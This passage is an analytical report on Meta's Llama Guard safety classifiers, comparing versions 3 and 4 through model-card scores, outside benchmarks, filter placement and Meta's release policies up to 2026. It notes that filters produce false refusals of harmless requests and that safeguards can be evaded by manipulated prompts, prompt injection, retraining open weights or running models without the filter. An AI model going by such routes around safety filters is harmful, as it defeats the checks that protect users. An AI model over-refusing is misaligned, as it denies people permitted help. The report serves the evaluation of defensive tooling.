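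Meta also claims that the phone version has a better F1 and a better false positive rate than the ordinary 1B model in English and in five of eight other languages. The scores on the card don't support this, since both measures improve only in English and Portuguese. F1 alone is equal or higher in four of the eight other languages (Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese), or in five of nine if Thai is included. Meta has published different scores for the same model elsewhere, including 0.782 for Hindi, but those also appear to show an equal or better F1 in only four of the eight.

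### Conversations about images

The 11B model reads one image along with the text of a conversation. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 22,500 prompts with images and 40,034 examples that also include a response. People wrote the prompts, and Meta's Llama models wrote both harmless and harmful responses. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the family, supplied the labels. The researchers also reused text-only examples from the 8B model's training set, with dummy images attached.

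The model uses the 13 MLCommons hazards and adds one rule to the privacy category. If a user shows a photograph of a real person and asks who it is, any response that tries to identify the person is unsafe, even if the name is wrong. The category's written definition covers only "sensitive, nonpublic personal information", which would not include a film star's name. Chi and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on a rule that is missing from the policy text in its input. A developer who read the definition would not expect an app that names politicians in news photographs to produce violations.

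| | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| Responses | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |

On Meta's internal test set, the model missed more than a third of the unsafe prompts but only about one in 12 unsafe responses. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to the ambiguity of prompts with images. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", whether the prompt is safe depends on which object the user means. The response usually makes that clear, so they recommend classifying the response in such cases. They also found that deliberate manipulation defeated prompt classification far more often than response classification.

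OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Chi and colleagues used for comparison, had a higher recall on prompts (0.843) but flagged 48.5% of the safe ones. Some of this is due to the scoring, because GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an item and they counted each refusal as "unsafe".

For responses, F1 ranged from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons. Specialized advice (0.764) and sex crimes (0.797) were also well below the overall score. The near-perfect weapons result is surprising because Llama Guard 2 missed about a quarter of unsafe text responses about weapons, but either figure is hard to interpret without the number of examples in each category.

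The model works best in English. Meta's documents differ on how it reads images. Chi and colleagues report that it divides an image into four parts of 560 by 560 pixels, while Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* gives a single size of 224 by 224. Small text in screenshots would be unreadable at the lower resolution. Meta's licence does not grant the usual rights to the weights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although they may use products that contain the model.

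### Filtering a chatbot

F1 measures the classifier alone, but a developer needs to know how a chatbot behaves with the filter attached. Meta measured this for Llama 3 405B with Llama Guard 3 8B, using two rates. The violation rate is how often the system gives an unsafe answer to prompts that try to elicit one, and the false refusal rate is how often it refuses a harmless request. To measure false refusals, Meta used borderline prompts, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

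The table shows how much each rate changes, compared with Llama 3 alone, when a filter checks the input, the output, or both.

| | Violations, both | Violations, output | Violations, input | False refusals, both | False refusals, output | False refusals, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | −75% | −76% | +102% | +25% | +95% |
| French | −59% | −45% | −38% | +29% | +4% | +27% |
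| German | −77% | −60% | −57% | +37% | +14% | +32% |
| Hindi | −71% | −54% | −54% | +62% | +14% | +60% |
| Italian | −48% | −34% | −34% | +29% | +5% | +27% |
| Portuguese | −65% | −57% | −51% | +39% | +13% | +35% |
| Spanish | −60% | −50% | −41% | +27% | +10% | +26% |
| Thai | −51% | −39% | −43% | +39% | +8% | +37% |

With both filters, violations fell by 65% on average. Filtering only the output achieved most of that reduction with a much smaller increase in false refusals. In English, output filtering alone left 25 of every 100 violations and increased false refusals by 25%. Adding the input filter left 14 violations but raised the increase in false refusals to 102%. An input filter has to judge a borderline question before the model answers it, while an output filter can let the question through and check whether the answer is harmful.

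These are relative changes, so their practical effect depends on the starting rates. If Llama 3 alone refused 5% of the borderline prompts, it would refuse about 6% with the output filter and 10% with both filters. If it started at 20%, the rates would be 25% and 40%.

Meta also broke down the English results by category. With both filters, violations fell by 100% for non-violent crimes, defamation, elections, intellectual property and sexual content, but by only 59% for child exploitation, 60% for privacy and 62% for self-harm. Violations did not change for indiscriminate weapons, where Llama 3 may have had few or none to remove. Many of the percentages seem to come from very small counts. The three figures for hate (36%, 82% and 91%) match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11, and those for child exploitation match 8, 9 and 10 out of 17. If the counts were that small, a single violation would noticeably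 change the percentage.

Meta used its own test prompts and trained the classifier partly on material it had collected for Llama 3's safety training. Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

Llama Guard 3 had a smaller effect on a public set of prompts. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 models for help with cyberattacks as part of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's suite of cybersecurity tests. Filtering both input and output reduced violations by 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B model. The false refusal rate was 2% with output filtering alone and 10% with both. Meta's internal test had shown a 100% reduction for non-violent crimes, the category that includes hacking. That figure seems to rest on very few violations, so a reduction of about half is probably the better estimate for requests of this kind.

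Filtering worked better against code interpreter abuse, where it reduced compliance with the test prompts to zero. Wan and colleagues still expected real attackers to find ways around the filter and advised developers to monitor use and run the code in an isolated environment.

### Meta's argument for open release

Meta argues that safety can come from filters around the model as well as from the model itself. It trains the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, then supplies filters that developers can add and adjust. For example, a developer can apply Llama Guard only to certain hazards. Meta encourages developers to treat its tools as a starting point and configure them for their own products.

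In support, Meta reports that Llama 3 405B with Llama Guard was at least as safe as two unnamed closed competitors in every language it tested, with competitive false refusal rates. Meta again used its internal prompts for the comparison.

Meta also presents openness as a safety measure. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the company argues that publishing models lets it learn from independent assessments of what they can do, which improves its own handling of risk. It also wrote that open sourcing AI "is not optional; it is essential", as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*.

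But Llama Guard is a separate program, so someone who downloads Llama 3 to write scam messages can run it without the filter. They can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals. Filters help a developer whose users might misbehave, but they don't stop the person running the model from misusing it.

Wan and colleagues' account of the risks reflects this distinction. They expect developers to install filters, so they judge risks to applications with the filters in place. For the risk that a model helps with phishing or malicious code, they describe filtering and monitoring as measures for "benign" or "benevolently hosted" services, which do not include an attacker's private copy of the model.

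Meta mainly argues that the model gives that attacker little beyond what is already available. Wan and colleagues judged its cybersecurity risks comparable to those of other open and closed models. In one study, 62 Meta volunteers attempted hacking challenges first with only the internet and then with Llama 3 405B as well, and the model gave them no significant advantage. In another, teams of two planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks, and those with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

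This is a better answer than the filter because it doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation, but it applies only to the models that Meta tested. Wan and colleagues note that results in the hacking study varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. A more capable model could fail the same tests, and Meta cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded.

### Safeguards in the Frontier AI Framework

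Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets out what the company would do with a more dangerous model. The policy covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta (2025) classes a model as high risk if it gives "significant uplift" towards such an attack, and will not release it unless mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack and the company cannot mitigate the risk. The mitigations it requires depend partly on how it plans to release the model.

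The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomes Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it a "refreshing concession" after the company's campaign for open-source AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *meta frontier ai framework*, is more critical. It calls Meta's examples of mitigations (fine-tuning, misuse filtering, blocking by sanctions list or location, and staged release) "not promising". The post interprets the policy as mostly a commitment to keep the weights of dangerous models private and offer the models, if at all, through an API. That reading fits the list, because misuse filtering and location blocks work only while Meta controls access, and others can undo fine-tuning once they have the weights.

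The next version of the policy, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, requires the company to consider attackers who can change an open-weight model's behaviour through further training. Meta also commits to training such a model on dangerous subjects before release, to estimate the highest capability others could reach with it. An attacker who can retrain a model can also run it without a filter, so by this standard Llama Guard should not count as a safeguard when Meta decides whether to publish weights.

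The same revision changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The 2025 version also allowed release once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate, so the change loosens the policy less than it sounds. A model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario.

Neither version of the policy deals with most of the hazards that Llama Guard covers. Hate, self-harm, defamation and child sexual exploitation fall outside the catastrophic risks it addresses, and Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes. For an open model, protection against these harms still depends on the model's training and on whether the person running it installs a filter.

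## Llama Guard 4 and the tests by other groups, 2025 and 2026

Llama Guard 4 is a single 12-billion-parameter model that replaces two version 3 models, the 8B text classifier and the 11B classifier for conversations about images. Meta released it in April 2025 for use with Llama 4, a family of models that read both text and images. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds version 3 overall. Two Alibaba teams ranked it below version 3, and a mostly academic group got mixed results.

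### Cutting down Llama 4 Scout

Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of Scout's layers contain 17 smaller networks called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router selects which of the other 16 also process it. Meta deleted the routers and the 16 routed experts, leaving a "dense" model, in which every token passes through the same parameters. It runs on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, according to *Welcoming Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face Hub* (Hugging Face, 2025).

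Meta did no further pretraining after removing the routed experts. The shared expert had been trained to work with them, so removing them probably reduced the model's ability, which the safety training then had to restore. Meta doesn't report how much ability the model lost.

For the safety training, Meta combined the data from the two version 3 models and added examples with several images, mostly two to five. It also added multilingual examples, some by expert human writers and some translated from English. About three quarters of the training data was text only and the rest included images, according to Meta's model card on Hugging Face.

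Llama Guard 4's main new ability is judging several images at once, whereas the version 3 vision model accepted only one. Meta tested it mostly with three images and warns that results may differ with many more.

The card and the documentation differ on what the model supports. The card lists multilingual text and mixed text and images, without restricting the language of text that accompanies an image. Meta asks for that text to be in English in the documentation, which also excludes images without text and AI-generated images. The card mentions neither exclusion. The limit on AI-generated images is hard to follow because developers often can't tell how a user's image was made.

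The documentation also gives older definitions of the hazard categories. For example, its sexual content category covers depictions of nude adults, while the category in the card covers only erotica. The documentation also omits claims that dangerous activities are safe, which the card includes under specialized advice. A developer who copies the documentation's wording may therefore get different verdicts from one who copies the card's.

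Developers can drop categories, as with earlier versions. In an example from Hugging Face, a user asks how to make a bomb. Llama Guard 4 returns "unsafe" and the code for indiscriminate weapons when it uses the full list, but it returns "safe" when that category and the two for violent and non-violent crimes are removed.

### Results on Meta's card

The table gives Meta's results for response classification. Parentheses show the change from Llama Guard 3 8B for text and from the 11B vision model for images. The column headings come from Hugging Face's release post because the copy of the card lacks them.

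| | Recall (change) | FPR (change) | F1 (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% (+4) | 11% (−3) | 61% (+8) |
| Multilingual | 43% (−2) | 3% (−1) | 51% (0) |
| Single image | 41% (+10) | 9% (0) | 38% (+8) |
| Multiple images | 61% (+20) | 9% (−1) | 52% (+17) |

Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of the unsafe responses in English and 57% in the seven other languages, where it caught slightly fewer than version 3. Its largest gain was with multiple images, but that comparison was uneven because the older model processed only the last image.

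If the changes are percentage points, subtracting them from version 4's scores gives the scores of the version 3 models on this test. Those scores are far below the ones Meta published for the same models in 2024.

| | Implied by version 4's card | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, English: recall | 65% | 93% |
| 8B, English: FPR | 14% | 4% |
| 8B, English: F1 | 53% | 94% |
| 11B, single image: recall | 31% | 92% |
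| 11B, single image: FPR | 9% | 2% |
| 11B, single image: F1 | 30% | 94% |

The F1 scores on the two cards, 61% for version 4 and 94% for version 3, are again not comparable. When Meta tested the two versions side by side, version 4 scored eight points higher.

Meta discloses two differences that could explain part of the gap. The new figures come from an in-house test set and give each of the 13 MLCommons hazards equal weight, so rare and difficult categories count as much as common ones. For Llama Guard 2, equal weighting would have lowered recall from about 0.9 to 0.82. Llama Guard 3's English recall fell by 28 points, so weighting alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

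The share of unsafe responses in the test also seems to have fallen. The English figures imply that it was roughly one in six, compared with more than four in ten in version 3's test. At the lower share, version 3 would still have an F1 of about 0.87 if it kept the recall and false positive rate on its own card, so most of the drop in its F1 probably comes from harder examples. Meta doesn't describe those examples, and version 4's card doesn't give item counts or results by category, or comment on the fall in version 3's scores.

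Meta left out competitors this time because they are "typically not aligned with the specific safety policy" that Llama Guard 4 was trained on. This is a fair reason, given how much the first version benefited from being tested on its own policy. But Meta also dropped the public datasets, which outsiders could have used to check its figures.

### False alarms in ordinary use

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 responses, of which 1% are unsafe. At the English rates on the model card, Llama Guard 4 catches 69 of the 100 unsafe responses. It also flags 11% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 1,089. Only 69 of its 1,158 flags, about 6%, are correct.

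With the rates on version 3's card, the same calculation gives 93 correct flags and 396 wrong ones, so 19% of the flags are correct. Ordinary traffic probably contains more plainly harmless responses than Meta's test does, which would reduce false positives. A developer should measure the false positive rate on a sample of real conversations before letting the classifier block anything.

### Filtering the input, the output or both

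Meta notes on the card that an input filter catches unsafe content early, while an output filter lets the chatbot try to respond safely to an unsafe request. Using both gives more protection.

Meta says that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering but also raised refusals more. It gives no numbers and warns that "your experience may vary". In version 3's results, by contrast, the output filter removed at least as many violations as the input filter in six of eight languages, with far fewer false refusals. Output filtering therefore looks like the better starting point, and an input filter makes sense where extra refusals do little harm. The card has no separate scores for prompt classification, which would help with this decision.

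Neither filter is immune to prompt injection. For detecting such attacks, Meta refers developers to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of much smaller classifiers released on the same day.

### Tests by makers of rival classifiers

Three reports from companies with their own classifiers compare version 4 with Llama Guard 3 8B on public datasets. The table gives average F1 scores in percent.

| Test | Version 3 8B | Version 4 | Highest score |
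|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard*, English prompts (7 datasets) | 79.4 | 75.9 | 90.0 |
| *Qwen3Guard*, English responses (7) | 70.7 | 67.5 | 83.9 |
| *Qwen3Guard*, responses in 17 languages | 65.8 | 53.4 | 78.1 |
| *OpenGuardrails*, English prompts (6) | 76.2 | 72.4 | 87.1 |
| *OpenGuardrails*, English responses (4) | 62.2 | 60.3 | 88.5 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, prompts (10) | 73.6 | 68.1 | 82.8 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, responses (7) | 72.8 | 67.9 | 85.7 |

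*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) followed the method of *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Its Llama Guard scores match that report's to the decimal on every dataset the two share, so its rows are not a separate test. Its averages differ because it used fewer datasets. The other report, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), comes from a different team at Alibaba, the company behind Qwen. That leaves two sets of measurements, both from Alibaba and with many datasets in common.

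In every row, a classifier from the team that ran the test scored highest. The Qwen team gave Qwen3Guard an extra advantage by counting whichever of its two settings, strict or loose, did better on each dataset. That produced the average of 90.0. With one setting throughout, it averages about 86. Alibaba trained YuFeng-XGuard partly on the training data of public benchmarks, including one used in its test. The gap between these classifiers and Llama Guard is therefore probably smaller on unfamiliar data.

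Version 4 scored lower than version 3 on all seven prompt datasets in the Qwen report and all ten in the YuFeng report. For English responses, it scored higher only on BeaverTails in both reports. The advantages described above don't explain this gap, because a rival has a reason to make both versions look weak but little reason to favour one over the other. The difference between the datasets' policies and Meta's doesn't explain it either, because the two versions were trained on nearly the same categories and should be affected similarly.

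The largest differences are outside English. In the Qwen team's multilingual test of responses, version 4 trailed version 3 by 12 to 13 points in French, Italian and Spanish, all of which Meta supports, whereas Meta's card shows no change in F1 across its seven languages. Version 4 also did worse on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, scoring 59.3 against version 3's 72.0.

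The absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking. On a dataset that both Alibaba teams call SafeRLHF, version 3 had an F1 of 45.2 in one report and 88.9 in the other. The teams must have used different samples or handled the labels differently.

Some results favour Llama Guard. One of the YuFeng team's datasets is built around harmless requests that look harmful. Versions 3 and 4 scored 36.7 and 34.0 on it, higher than every other classifier except the two YuFeng models. On SEval2.0, a benchmark for telling harmful content from constructive responses, version 4 scored nine points higher than version 3 on prompts but six points lower on responses.

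### Rules from law and industry

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers, including every main version of Llama Guard for text. Most of the researchers work at universities, and two are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work. None of the 19 classifiers is a Virtue AI product.

They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, professional guidelines and European regulations, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 safety rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule. For each unsafe example, the researchers generated a safe one on the same topic, which makes the test harder than one with obviously harmless examples. The table gives F1 in percent.

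| Source of the rules | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 1B | Version 3 8B | Version 4 | Best of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging platforms | 33.1 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Online communities | 38.4 | 60.9 | 47.2 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 75.7 |
| Streaming services | 32.7 | 55.6 | 46.5 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 79.2 |
| EU AI Act | 13.0 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 5.3 | 67.9 |
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | 16.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 32.7 | 6.0 | 81.7 |
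| Staff rules, service firms | 25.6 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 27.4 | 36.3 | 84.6 |
| Staff rules, consumer firms | 17.3 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 26.8 | 39.9 | 81.6 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 58.5 | 90.4 |
| Law | 11.8 | 62.2 | 48.1 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 80.2 |
| Education | 15.2 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 80.0 |
| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 | 64.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 51.8 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 89.1 |

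Version 4 scored higher than version 3 8B in ten of the twelve rows, which is the best outside support for Meta's claim. It also did better on Instagram's rules, which Meta wrote. Average F1 on these rules, over 23 categories, rose from 0.294 for version 1 to 0.605 for version 4, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 for version 3 to 0.734 for version 4.

Version 4 flagged almost none of the unsafe examples for the two sets of European rules. Its recall on the AI Act examples was 3.8%, compared with 38.7% for version 3 8B. Many of these rules cover subjects that aren't on Meta's hazard list, such as subliminal manipulation and bias in insurance. That explains why both models scored low, but not why version 4 scored so much lower than version 3 8B.

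Half of the examples are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. Version 4 scores above that only on cybersecurity. On the legal examples, the F1 and recall of both version 4 and version 2 imply a precision of about 50%, which is no better than chance. Version 2 scores higher there only because it flagged more examples, both safe and unsafe. Version 2's lead on code generation is more meaningful because its recall and implied precision are both higher.

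The 1B model's implied precision is about 50% in every row, no better than chance. Kang and colleagues cite its higher average (0.485, against 0.423 for the 8B model) as evidence that smaller classifiers can do better than larger ones. The near-constant scores look more like a failure of the model, or of how the researchers ran it, than an advantage of its size.

Red Hat AI, which publishes a compressed copy of Llama Guard 4, tested both the copy and the original on public data. The original caught 93% of the harmful requests in one part of AdvBench, 71% of the harmful texts in another, and 78% of the prompts in a dataset called AART. Its F1 scores on these sets imply a precision of 100%, so the sets probably contain only unsafe items and can't be used to measure false alarms. The compressed copy's recall was within about 1.5 points of the original's on all three. Red Hat's results don't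 include scores for version 3.

Taken together, the outside tests don't support a general claim that version 4 matches or exceeds version 3, though Meta may be right about its own policy and test set. A developer who already uses Llama Guard 3 8B for text, especially in languages other than English, should compare the two versions on their own data before switching.

### The series in late 2026

Meta doesn't appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. In its documentation, Meta calls version 4 its latest safeguard model and recommends keeping Llama Guard 3 1B for phones and other small devices. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark published in August, includes versions 1 to 4 and none newer. It marks all of them as unable to take custom categories, although Meta documents how to write such categories.

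Meta's newer models belong to a family called Muse. The first, Muse Spark, was closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a turn away from the open-weights strategy. With a closed model, Meta runs the filters itself and users can't remove them.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that, without mitigations, Meta could not rule out that the model would reach the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of mitigations had lowered the risk. It tested the model both alone and with its system-level safeguards, but it doesn't describe the full set of safeguards, to avoid "disclosure that would weaken its protections". For Llama Guard, by contrast, Meta published the classifier's weights and policy. Meta still advises developers using Muse Spark 1.1 to add their own safeguards,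 matched to their application's policy, and to restrict which tools the model can use, but it doesn't recommend a particular classifier.

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local use (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Once again, anyone who runs the model on their own computer decides whether to install a filter. In September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

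Several organisations still offered Llama Guard in mid-2026, though their listings don't show how many developers use it. NVIDIA hosts version 4 and repeats Meta's model card. Microsoft's model catalogue includes Llama Guard 3 1B, and Mozilla.ai supports Llama Guard in any-guardrail, a library for running different safety classifiers.
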